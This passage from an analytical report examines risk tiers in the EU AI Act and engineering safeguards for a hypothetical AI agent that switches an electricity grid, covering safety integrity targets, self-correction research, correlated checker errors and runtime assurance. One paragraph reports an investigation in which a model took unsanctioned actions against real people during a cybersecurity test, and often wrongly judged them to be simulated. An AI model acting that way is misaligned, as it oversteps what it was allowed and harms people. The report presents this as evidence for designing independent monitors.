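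Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a rule against considering cost leads people to weigh it without disclosing that they do. They also doubt that "state of the art", the other standard in the draft, gives a principled point at which to stop reducing risk, because in practice it tends to mean whatever leading companies do. They note that Google announced in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept, for fear of falling behind OpenAI. They prefer ALARP, which allows cost to count but gives safety more weight, especially for graver risks.

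They acknowledge a serious objection to their own proposal, which is that a provider allowed to weigh costs against other people's safety has a stake in the outcome, whereas "as far as possible" at least signals that saving money is no excuse. They propose giving regulators and affected groups a say in what counts as acceptable. The legislators kept the Parliament's phrase about technical feasibility but dropped its provision for involving outside experts and stakeholders in this judgement, so the final Act mostly lacks this remedy.

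### A safety target worked through

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety functions, converts a tolerated accident rate into a requirement for the equipment that prevents the accident. Engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without protection, decide how often they will tolerate it, and divide the tolerated rate by the estimated rate.

The switching agent makes a little over 900 unsafe proposals a year. Suppose that about one in 4,500 of them would energise a line while a crew is working on it. Without protection this would happen 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. The protection is an interlock, a simple device that refuses to close a breaker while the line is earthed for repair. If the operator tolerates 0.0001 such events a year, or one in 10,000 years, the calculation is

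0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005.

The interlock may therefore fail on at most 5 of every 10,000 occasions when the crew needs it. Engineers call this fraction the probability of failure on demand. The ranges below come from a poster by the equipment maker PR electronics; the third column is the reciprocal of the second.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent use |
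| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A target of 0.0005 is in level 3, but not every level 3 interlock meets it. A level 3 interlock that fails with probability 0.0009 would allow 0.2 × 0.0009 = 0.00018 events a year, almost twice the tolerated rate. The manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs explains that the second column applies to functions that face at most one demand a year, such as an interlock needed once in five years. Engineers would use the hourly figures for a filter that had to catch all 900 unsafe proposals, because it would face demands more often than that.

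Several safeguards can meet the target together. If a control engineer catches 95% of these dangerous commands and an interlock has a failure probability of 0.01, the combined failure probability is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so an interlock at the better end of level 1 would be enough to meet the target. But multiplying is only valid if the two fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty record of which lines are earthed, they will fail together, and the true figure could be close to 0.05. The engineer alone can't reduce the risk much in any case. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* treats an automatic function that cuts risk by a factor of ten or less as below level 1, and an engineer who catches 90% of the commands cuts risk by a factor of ten.

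The required level depends on the event rate the operator chooses to tolerate. An operator that tolerated one event in 1,000 years would need only level 2. Under ALARP, an operator that meets its target must still look for further precautions. Even if the danger always fell on the same worker, a risk of 0.0001 a year would be in HSE's middle region, where this requirement applies.

Suppose a better sensor would halve the remaining risk, and that each event kills one person. Over 20 years the sensor would prevent 0.00005 × 20 = 0.001 deaths. If the operator values preventing a death at €4 million, the benefit is €4,000, and an expected-harm calculation would support paying up to that amount. With a disproportion factor of 10, which is at the upper end of what HSE has used, ALARP would require the sensor at any price up to €40,000. Read literally, "as far as technically feasible" would require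 it at any price.

### Why a learned system resists such a figure

The figure of 0.0005 is meaningful for the interlock because its manufacturer can count failures among thousands of identical relays, and the operator can test the interlock at intervals. According to an IEC presentation (2022), safety integrity covers both random dangerous failures in hardware and systematic ones, such as those in software. The agent's mistakes are largely systematic. A flaw in what the model has learned tends to cause the same mistake whenever similar circumstances recur, so the failure rate depends on which circumstances arise. A rate measured in a mild year may be a poor guide to the rate in an ice storm, when half the network is in an unusual configuration and crews are out everywhere.

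Collecting the evidence from operation would take too long, because demonstrating 0.0005 statistically requires thousands of representative dangerous cases and only one occurs on the network every five years. Simulation can produce cases faster, but the result then depends on how well the simulator reproduces situations that nobody has seen. Much of the evidence also stops applying each time the provider replaces the underlying model.

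Ordinary software poses part of this problem too. IEC 61508 addresses it by prescribing stricter development methods at higher levels, such as tracing each safety requirement to the code that fulfils it. These methods work because programmers wrote the logic and reviewers can read it. A language model has billions of weights that nobody wrote, and an engineer learns nothing from reviewing them line by line. The 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

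The usual solution is to assign the safety target to the interlock and not rely on the agent's good behaviour to meet it. This is sound engineering, but it limits how useful safety targets are for AI law. They can justify strict requirements for the equipment around the agent, but are much less useful for deciding how much documentation, testing or human oversight the agent itself needs.

### Rights and the refusal to average

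The ban on social scoring rests on the view that some ways of treating people are wrong whatever they achieve. Weighing harms against benefits would not yield such a ban, since social scoring might well have large measurable benefits for somebody. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes a few rights absolute, such as the prohibition of torture. It allows limits on most of the others, provided that the limits have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and are proportionate. Only a small core is therefore beyond all trade-offs. For the rest, the argument is that benefits to many people don't by themselves make up for a violation of one person's right.

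A tier boundary based on rights depends more on which right is at stake and whether the interference can be justified than on the total harm. For example, one rule makes a listed system high-risk whenever it profiles people, however accurate the profiles are.

In May 2026, the Commission's research directorate published *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a method for assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights. Mantelero wrote it for researchers who apply for EU funding and for the experts who review the ethics of their proposals. He designed the method to match the AI Act, but according to its legal notice it is not official EU guidance, so it creates no duties under the Act.

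The assessor rates the risk to each right separately, based on likelihood and severity. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with the number of people exposed. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to undo it. Each right receives a rating of low, medium, high or very high, and the assessor neither converts these ratings into numbers nor averages them across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Mantelero had already explained the reasoning in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). He rejects composite indices because a mild effect on one right cannot compensate for a serious effect on another. He also criticises scoring schemes from the Council of Europe and Canada, whose federal government adds up points from a long questionnaire to place a system in one of four levels.

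An assessor might rate the effect of a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as medium on privacy, medium on access to social assistance, low on freedom of expression and very high on non-discrimination. Averaging these ratings on a scale of 1 to 4 would give 2.25, which would make the tool look moderately risky. Mantelero's method keeps the "very high" rating on record and requires the designers to address discrimination specifically. The worst-score rule in the ARC framework for AI agents would also put the tool in the top tier, but that single label doesn't show which right is in danger.

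The method still requires the assessor to combine verbal levels within each right, so two careful assessors can disagree about whether exposure is "medium" or "high". The note also cites only the 2024 text of the Act. Assessors' lack of knowledge may be a bigger problem. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many developers, sellers and users of high-risk AI don't know how to assess or mitigate risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights involved remains low.

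A binding counterpart takes effect on 2 December 2027, when Article 27 of the Act will start requiring certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. These deployers include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026) invites comments on a draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, report the results to the supervising authority and update the information when it changes. Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, so the network operator will not have to do this assessment for the switching agent. The exemption makes sense for an agent that opens breakers, but less so for one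 that decides which districts lose power first in a shortage, since that choice can discriminate.

### What risk matrices get wrong

Many organisations assign tiers with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands. The ISO 26262 table for road vehicles is similar but uses three factors. The risk graph that Engineers Ireland describes uses four factors to determine the required safety integrity level: the severity of an event, its probability, people's exposure, and their chance of avoiding the event.

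The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Tony Cox. It argues, among other things, that bands hide large differences and exaggerate small ones. In the vehicle table, situations that take up 1.1% and 9.9% of operating time get the same grade, although one is nine times as common as the other, while situations at 0.9% and 1.1% get different grades.

Matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten. Blackout A happens 0.09 times a year and costs €9 million, and blackout B happens 0.11 times a year and costs €1.1 million. Both costs fall in the band from €1 million to €10 million, but B is in a higher likelihood band, so the matrix ranks B above A. Yet the expected annual loss is €810,000 for A and €121,000 for B. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when likelihood and severity are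 negatively correlated. This is common because the worst accidents tend to be rare.

Defenders of matrices reply that matrices are for sorting, and that someone without good figures can't calculate expected losses anyway. This defence is fair for a first pass through a hundred AI systems, most of which are nowhere near a boundary, but weak when a matrix decides whether a particular system needs outside assessment. In that case, the assessor could at least write down the estimated range for each factor and check whether the tier changes within those ranges. The critique largely doesn't apply to the EU Act, whose tiers come from lists, but it does apply to the risk management that providers of high-risk systems must carry out, if they use a matrix for it.

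### The jump at the boundary and its cost

Duties increase sharply at the high-risk threshold, even though risk itself changes gradually. A provider whose system falls just inside the high-risk class needs a risk management system, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment, while one whose system falls just outside may need none of these. This gives providers an incentive to describe or redesign a product so that it stays just outside the class. The exemptions for listed systems that pose no significant risk create a second such threshold. FRA warns that reading them broadly would open loopholes, because even simple systems can give inaccurate or biased results that affect people's rights.

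How much the jump matters depends on its cost, and the available estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. All date from 2021 and concern the Commission's proposal. The main source is a study for the Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, which used an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop as its standard case. The Commission then published lower figures with its proposal, counting human oversight separately and assuming that many companies already took some of the measures. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, published a far higher estimate of the cost to a small or medium-sized business.

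| Origin | What the estimate covers | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CEPS study | Meeting all requirements from scratch | about €29,000 |
| CEPS study | A new quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then about €71,000 a year |
| Commission | Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 |
| Commission | Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 |
| Commission | Human oversight, which the deployer pays for | €5,000–8,000 a year |
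| Center for Data Innovation | A smaller business that deploys one high-risk system | up to €400,000 |

The Center also predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of CEPS disputed this in September 2021, objecting that the Center had applied a figure from their study far too widely. The study gave €29,000, or 17% of development cost, as the maximum extra cost for a high-risk system, which applied only if a company had none of the required measures in place. The Commission expected high-risk systems to be a small share of the market.

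CEPS makes the stronger case on the totals, but the Center's figure for a single small company isn't absurd. A company with no quality management system has to pay for one however many high-risk products it sells, so the cost per system falls from at least €193,000 with one product to about €19,000 with ten. The jump in cost is therefore steepest for a start-up with one product. All of these figures are estimates, since the high-risk requirements haven't started to apply, and the 2021 figures were not made with an agent in mind whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months.

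Supporters of tiers reply that duties inside the high-risk class vary with the risk. Article 14, for instance, requires human oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. This makes duties more gradual above the high-risk threshold but not below it, where "baseline plus" would help more. Supporters also reply that duties which rose smoothly with risk would require someone to measure the risk of every system precisely, even spam filters. A crude threshold takes less work to apply, at least for the large majority of systems that are far from it.

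### Harms that are uncertain or thinly spread

For some harms, nobody can give a useful probability. If experts' estimates of the chance that the agent will mishandle a once-in-a-century storm range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the choice of safety level depends on which expert is asked. For such cases, EU law has the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before the science is settled. Teichmann sees the Act's bans as an application of this principle.

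The precautionary principle is a good reason not to treat an unknown probability as zero. It is less useful for drawing boundaries, because almost any new technology could conceivably cause serious harm and the principle doesn't specify how plausible the harm has to be. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour ALARP, a more modest approach that involves resolving uncertainty in favour of safety while still weighing each precaution against its cost. A list of uses avoids the difficulty, since a provider only has to know what the system is for.

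The tiers don't reflect the total of small harms to many people, even when it is easy to calculate. Suppose a shopping site's recommendations lead 20 million customers to waste €1 each a year, or €20 million in total. Without an interlock, the agent in the example above would kill 0.2 people a year, which comes to €800,000 at €4 million per death. The recommender's expected harm is 25 times greater, yet product suggestions are in the Act's lowest tier.

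There are decent reasons to put severe harm to one person above small harms spread across many. A shopper who loses a euro is barely affected and can go elsewhere, while a line worker can lose everything and had no choice about the risk. ALARP limits also concern the risk to an individual. But these reasons only work if expected harm is no longer the main justification, or if severe harms are given much more than proportional weight. They are also weaker when the scattered harm isn't financial. A hiring tool that slightly lowers the chances of everyone with a foreign surname does little measurable harm to any one applicant but considerable harm to the group. The EU list and Mantelero's method can both account for this case, because the list includes hiring and the method includes exposure as a factor. Consumer, data protection and platform laws cover some other cases of scattered harm.

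### Politics and the case for lists

Some critics say that the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses reflects political bargaining more than measured risk. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that much of the Act has little empirical support and doesn't weigh risks against benefits. The negotiations support him, because the list changed between versions although nobody published a measurement showing that the risks had changed. In December 2022 the member states' governments removed three uses from the draft list, including police detection of deepfakes, and added two, critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. In June 2023 the European Parliament added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final text left them out.

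One reply is to accept the description but deny that it is a criticism. In a 2000 communication that Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote, the Commission called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". There is no technical answer to whether wrongly refusing someone asylum is worse than a three-hour blackout, and elected legislators have a better claim to decide it than a standards committee or a provider's safety team. This reply defends the ranking of values but doesn't excuse ignoring evidence about how often the systems fail, which is a factual question.

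The practical reply is that lists give legal certainty and are easy to administer. An authority can show that a recruitment tool belongs on the Annex III list without auditing anyone's probability estimates. FRA, which would like stronger protection of rights, also argues that the Act can give businesses legal certainty if authorities implement it as intended. So far the certainty is only partial. In appliedAI's 2023 study of the draft Act, 40% of the systems had no clear tier. There is also still room to dispute what counts as a safety component in critical infrastructure.

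Lists can also reflect the evidence if someone updates them. Article 7 lets the Commission add or remove uses within the eight areas, on criteria that include harm already caused, the number of people affected, how easily the outcome can be reversed and the benefits of the system. This is close to an expected-harm test with extra weight for vulnerable people. The Commission must also consider once a year whether the list needs changing, and incident reports from high-risk systems should eventually provide evidence for that decision. Those reports will come from systems already on the list, so evidence for adding a use will have to come from elsewhere.

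## Detecting and correcting the system's own errors

The switching agent makes 2.5 unsafe proposals a day, and the best place to stop one is inside the system, before it reaches an engineer or a breaker. Vendors and researchers use "self-correction" for four quite different ways of dealing with such errors:

- revision, in which the model looks at its own answer again and may change it
- checking, in which a separate component examines the answer and rejects it if it looks unsafe
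- fallback, in which the system hands control to something simpler or retreats to a safe state
- repair, in which the provider changes the system after finding a fault

A vendor that advertises a "self-correcting" agent could mean that it uses revision, a checker or a fallback. Revision relies on the same model that made the mistake, whereas a good checker or fallback can work even if the model is very poor at detecting its own errors.

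### What Article 15(4) requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The requirement covers faults in the system's environment as well as its own, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. For the switching agent, these would include a current sensor stuck at one value, an engineer who types the wrong line number, and another control program that opens a breaker at the same moment.

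The provider must take technical and organisational measures, but the Act mostly leaves the choice open. Technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", is one way to achieve robustness. A provider therefore doesn't break the Act merely by having no backup controller. Still, without one, the provider of an agent that operates breakers would find it hard to argue that the agent is as resilient as possible.

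Article 15 sets no maximum error rate either. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so the network operator would learn about the 0.5% error rate but not necessarily whether those errors come in clusters.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. Suppose the agent predicts little demand in one district and therefore cuts it off first in a shortage. The meters there then accurately record low consumption. The agent learns from these readings as if they showed low demand, and the next winter it predicts even less.

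The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change Article 15(4), but for AI in products such as medical devices, it allows limits on the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 where product safety law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The limits can't apply to the switching agent, because it is high-risk under Annex III.

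### Can language models correct their own answers?

Early enthusiasm for having models revise their answers was based partly on flawed experiments. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, with no outside information. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had found gains because the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, but a system in a control room would have no correct answers to check against.

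Those models are now obsolete, and later studies have looked more closely at when revision works and why it fails. A model that leaves an error in place may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to but fail to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the first part of the model's own answer. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

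blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 28% of the time after its own, would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.28 ÷ 0.80 = 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had most of the ability needed to correct these errors. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. Ordinary training conversations almost never include someone correcting a mistake halfway through, while text generated by reasoning models contains many such corrections.

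The benefit may be much smaller in practice, because the errors behind these figures were planted. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

More recent results are better, at least for some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on six benchmarks. One benchmark consisted of satisfiability problems, in which the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. These values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors on these problems and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong.

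On tests of general reasoning and expert knowledge, revision changed up to 13.25% of answers from right to wrong. The highest rate was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice reasoning questions, where revision made more than a third of its correct answers wrong. Revision also fixed nearly as many wrong answers, so the model's accuracy fell only from 35% to 34.5%.

Even so, revision improved scores on every benchmark when Stav and colleagues pooled the five models' results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports gains on complex tasks, which were steadier when models could consult outside sources. The blanket 2023 claim that models can't correct their own reasoning no longer holds.

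More accurate models are not necessarily better at correcting themselves. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while two weaker models corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. A plausible explanation is that the few errors a strong model still makes are the hard ones. The model that corrected 29.1% of its errors detected only 10.1%, so it presumably fixed many answers by solving the problem again without noticing what was wrong. That is fine for a mathematics test but less useful as a safety control, where an operator needs to know that something went wrong.

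Revision is also riskier for the agent than for the models in these experiments, because the agent is already right 99.5% of the time. Suppose revision fixes 66% of the 2.5 unsafe proposals, or 1.65 a day. It helps only if it makes fewer than 1.65 of the other 497.5 proposals unsafe, which is about one in 300. If it made 1% of them unsafe, the total would rise to

2.5 − 1.65 + 4.975 = 5.8 unsafe proposals a day.

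A rate below one in 300 may be achievable. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model on the satisfiability problems, changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones. But the provider would have to measure the rate on thousands of switching proposals.

Revision is also less necessary on the tasks where it works best. If a fixed rule can establish that a switching sequence would leave a hospital without supply, an ordinary program can apply that rule the same way every time.

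A model that judges an action correctly may still not act on that judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) investigated a July 2026 incident in which models took unsanctioned actions against real people during a cybersecurity test. The incident caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated repeats of the test, one model frequently went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

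So a model could pass a test on which switching actions are dangerous and still carry out a dangerous one. The model in the investigation also often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated, so a monitor shouldn't take a model's stated reasons at face value. It seems safer to check in a separate step whether an action is harmful, and to block it if it is. Even a copy of the same model doing this check might stop some harmful actions, though how many would depend on how often it made the same mistake.

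### Checkers that share the agent's mistakes

Unlike a checker that revises proposals, one that only passes or rejects them can't make a safe proposal unsafe. When it wrongly rejects a safe proposal, it still delays work, which can cause harm in an emergency. If the agent makes 2.5 unsafe proposals a day, a checker that misses 10% of them lets through an average of one every four days.

But suppose the provider measured the 10% on a textbook collection of unsafe switching actions. The agent's own mistakes may be different. If the agent and the checker both learned from manuals that use an outdated symbol for an earthing switch, they will misread the same diagrams. Suppose 20% of the agent's unsafe proposals come from this shared flaw. The checker misses all of those and 10% of the rest:

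0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28.

So 28% get through, or 0.7 a day, almost three times as many as the operator expected. The table compares two ways to reduce that number.

| Checker | Unsafe proposals passed | Number a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses 10%, no shared flaw | 10% | 0.25 |
| Misses 10%, shared flaw behind 20% of errors | 28% | 0.70 |
| Misses 1%, shared flaw behind 20% of errors | 20.8% | 0.52 |
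| Misses 10%, shared flaw behind 10% of errors | 19% | 0.475 |

Making the checker ten times better at everything outside the shared flaw helps slightly less than halving the flaw. Adding a second checker with the same flaw would also leave 0.52 errors a day, even if it were otherwise fully independent of the first.

The 20% is invented, but researchers have measured how often language models fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and also between more accurate models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same statements, using 15 open models from five families. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation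 of ρ, the share of false statements that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false statements, both would accept the same false statement 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and 5% of the time if the better model's errors were all shared. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' written answers. If the models' errors were correlated to the same degree, both would accept 2.1% of the false statements, about four times the independent rate.

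Buying the checker from a different developer seems to help little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement also depends on how often each model is wrong, so a more independent checker that makes more mistakes may not reduce it.

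Another reason is that some cases are hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports tests of how well models infer what their teammates know or intend. Copies of one model failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Differences in difficulty alone accounted for joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Mixing models removes the errors peculiar to one model, but not the errors on cases that all of them find hard. An ice storm could well be such a case for an electricity network.

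None of these experiments involved one model checking another's switching actions. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more strongly correlated when a model judges another model's output than when both judge fixed statements, so their figures may be too optimistic for this purpose.

An engineer can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by separately asking the agent and the checker whether they accept "line 7 is earthed" and whether they accept "line 7 is not earthed". If both accept both statements, they certainly share an error. In an illustration by Gorbett and colleagues, two models share ten errors across 100 such pairs. Six show up as contradictions. In the other four, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks exactly like a correct answer. The test therefore gives a minimum count of shared errors and can't show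 that a checker is independent.

Building a checker differently from the agent it checks is probably the surest way to keep the two from making the same errors. A conventional program can calculate from the network's layout whether a sequence would energise an earthed line, and it can take its readings from sensors on the line rather than from the record the agent uses. The program can also be wrong, for instance when its layout is out of date, but its errors are less likely to coincide with those of a language model. A control engineer can then review what the checker passes.

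### Runtime assurance, step by step

A checker that looks at one proposal at a time can miss a danger that builds up over many harmless-looking actions, such as a cable that slowly overheats. Runtime assurance is a design for dangers of this kind, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one brings the system close to a safety limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. For the switching agent it could work as follows:

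1. Engineers define the limit as something they can measure. Suppose the cable must not exceed 90 °C.
2. They build a baseline controller with a single task, which is to move load from this cable to its neighbour by fixed rules. It is simple enough for them to verify thoroughly.
3. They work out how fast the situation can deteriorate. Suppose the heaviest load that the agent could put on the cable would heat it by 2 °C a minute. The monitor reads the temperature once a minute, and the baseline controller needs 3 minutes to move the load.
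4. They calculate the takeover point. The cable could go on heating for 1 + 3 = 4 minutes, which adds 8 °C, and the sensor may read 2 °C too low. The monitor must therefore act at 90 − 8 − 2 = 80 °C.
5. In operation, the agent stays in control as long as the reading is below 80 °C. At 80 °C the monitor cuts the agent off from the breakers and the baseline controller moves the load.
6. The agent gets control back only after the cable has cooled to, say, 70 °C. Without this gap, control could flick back and forth between the two.

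The temperature threshold alone is not enough, because the baseline controller can succeed only if the neighbouring cable has room for the extra load. The monitor must therefore also intervene before the agent uses up that spare capacity. In general, the agent may operate only in conditions from which the baseline controller could still return the network to safety.

As with an interlock, the case for the cable's safety doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. Engineers have to verify the baseline controller, the monitor and the switch between the two controllers, none of which contains a language model. The provider could replace the agent's model without repeating this verification, as long as the new agent can't heat the cable faster than the assumed 2 °C a minute.

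Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, observe that replacing an AI with a conventional system at safety thresholds is widely applicable but limits what the AI can do. In the example, the 10 °C margin leaves cable capacity that the agent can never use. They also mention predictive safety filters, which use a mathematical model of the process to predict where a proposed action would lead and change the action only if no safe way to continue would remain. This can waste less capacity, but the protection depends on how accurate the model is.

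Runtime assurance does not help against dangers that arise suddenly. A power line under repair goes live instantly, with no gradual rise for a monitor to detect, so an interlock has to block the command to energize it. Runtime assurance is also hard to apply where nobody can measure how close the system is to a limit, such as the point at which a decision about someone's benefits becomes unjust.

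### When no safe state exists

Railway signals turn red when they fail, because a stationary train is usually safe. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state to fall back on, and neither does a hospital's power supply. If the protection system responds to a fault in the agent by opening every breaker, the crews on the lines are safe, but patients on ventilators depend on batteries and a generator that may not start. Freezing the network in its current configuration isn't reliably safe either, since one that suits the load at 3 a.m. may overload a cable when demand rises in the morning.

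Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can stop after a fault without causing harm, and fail-operational if it has to keep working. A hospital's supply has to be fail-operational, so a second controller must be able to run the network until the repair is finished, even if less efficiently. Article 15(4) mentions backup and fail-safe plans as alternatives, but a plan that only switches the system off would not be adequate here.

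Suppose the agent hands over control ten times a year and the backup fails to take over 1% of the time. The hospital then has to rely on its generator once in ten years. If the generator also fails to start 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the hospital loses all power once in 1,000 years. In 2012 Hurricane Sandy both cut the mains supply to the NYU Langone hospital in New York and flooded parts of its backup system, and staff had to evacuate about 300 patients.

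Sometimes the safe state for one person is dangerous for another. For example, a crew working on a power line needs it to be dead, while a hospital supplied by that line needs it to be live. No fallback can resolve this conflict once it arises, so the operator has to prevent it through planning. If two lines supply the hospital, the operator could confirm before work starts on one that the second line can carry the full load, and bar the agent from switching the second line until the work is finished.

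### Changing a system after its approval

Checkers and fallbacks leave the flaw in place, so the same unsafe proposals will recur until the provider repairs the agent. Article 20 of the AI Act requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The quickest remedy is often to restrict the agent, for instance by blocking it from one type of substation, while engineers work on the model. But a repair can introduce new errors, and whoever approved the agent saw evidence only about the old version.

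The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faced this problem with AI that manufacturers want to keep improving. In 2019 it proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance. The current, non-binding version of its advice is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, to which the FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance gives these names:

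- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, including its methods for managing data, retraining the model, evaluating performance and updating devices.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

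The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

A plan for the switching agent could have the same structure, although the FDA has no authority over electricity networks. The planned change might be to retrain the agent every three months on the latest network layout. Under the protocol, the provider could test each new version on 20,000 simulated cases kept out of training, and release that version only if it performs no worse than the old one. At an error rate of 0.5%, the old version would make about 100 unsafe proposals, give or take 20. A new version with a rate of 0.7% would make about 140, which is probably too many to attribute to chance. With only 1,000 cases, the counts would be about five and seven, and chance could easily explain the difference.

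The provider should test for rare dangers separately. If the new version makes no mistakes in 1,000 simulated cases with a crew on the line, the provider can be about 95% confident that the version's failure rate in such cases is below 0.3%. That limit is still too high to do without the interlock, so the plan should exclude any change to the interlock.

The AI Act has a similar mechanism in Article 43(4). A high-risk system that continues to learn in use doesn't need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first one, because those changes don't count as a substantial modification. Both schemes work best for narrow, foreseeable changes. A plan to "replace the language model with a better one" gives a regulator almost no information about how the new agent will behave, so the regulator would have good reason to reject it.

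Uncontrolled learning in use undermines an earlier approval because the evidence soon describes a system that no longer exists. If the agent updates itself every night, the version that the provider tested runs for one day. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of making the agent noticeably more dangerous. The chance that at least one update in a year does so is

1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ = 97%.

Monitoring might catch a slow decline, but until it does, the agent keeps switching live breakers. If the provider has sold the agent to ten network operators and each copy learns locally, one approval soon covers ten different agents.

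Learning from feedback can also make the agent less safe. If it learns from which proposals engineers accept, it may learn to make proposals that look familiar, whether or not they are safe. Even if the provider installs no updates, the agent can change if the provider rents the language model from a developer who replaces it without notice. The provider therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version. It also has to retest the checker after every change to the agent, because a checker that missed 10% of the old agent's unsafe proposals may miss far more of the new one's.

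## Security controls and how they rise with the tier

Checkers and fallbacks work best against accidental mistakes. An attacker who learns which unsafe proposals a checker misses will try to cause them. Engineers also can't count attacks the way they count relay failures, because attackers change their methods when a defence works. The main US government scheme therefore grades security requirements by how much damage a successful attack would do, without considering how likely one is.

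### From an impact rating to a list of controls

US federal agencies have to rate their systems under FIPS 199, a standard that NIST issued in 2004. An agency rates each system as low, moderate or high for three kinds of loss:

- loss of confidentiality, when someone reads information they shouldn't see
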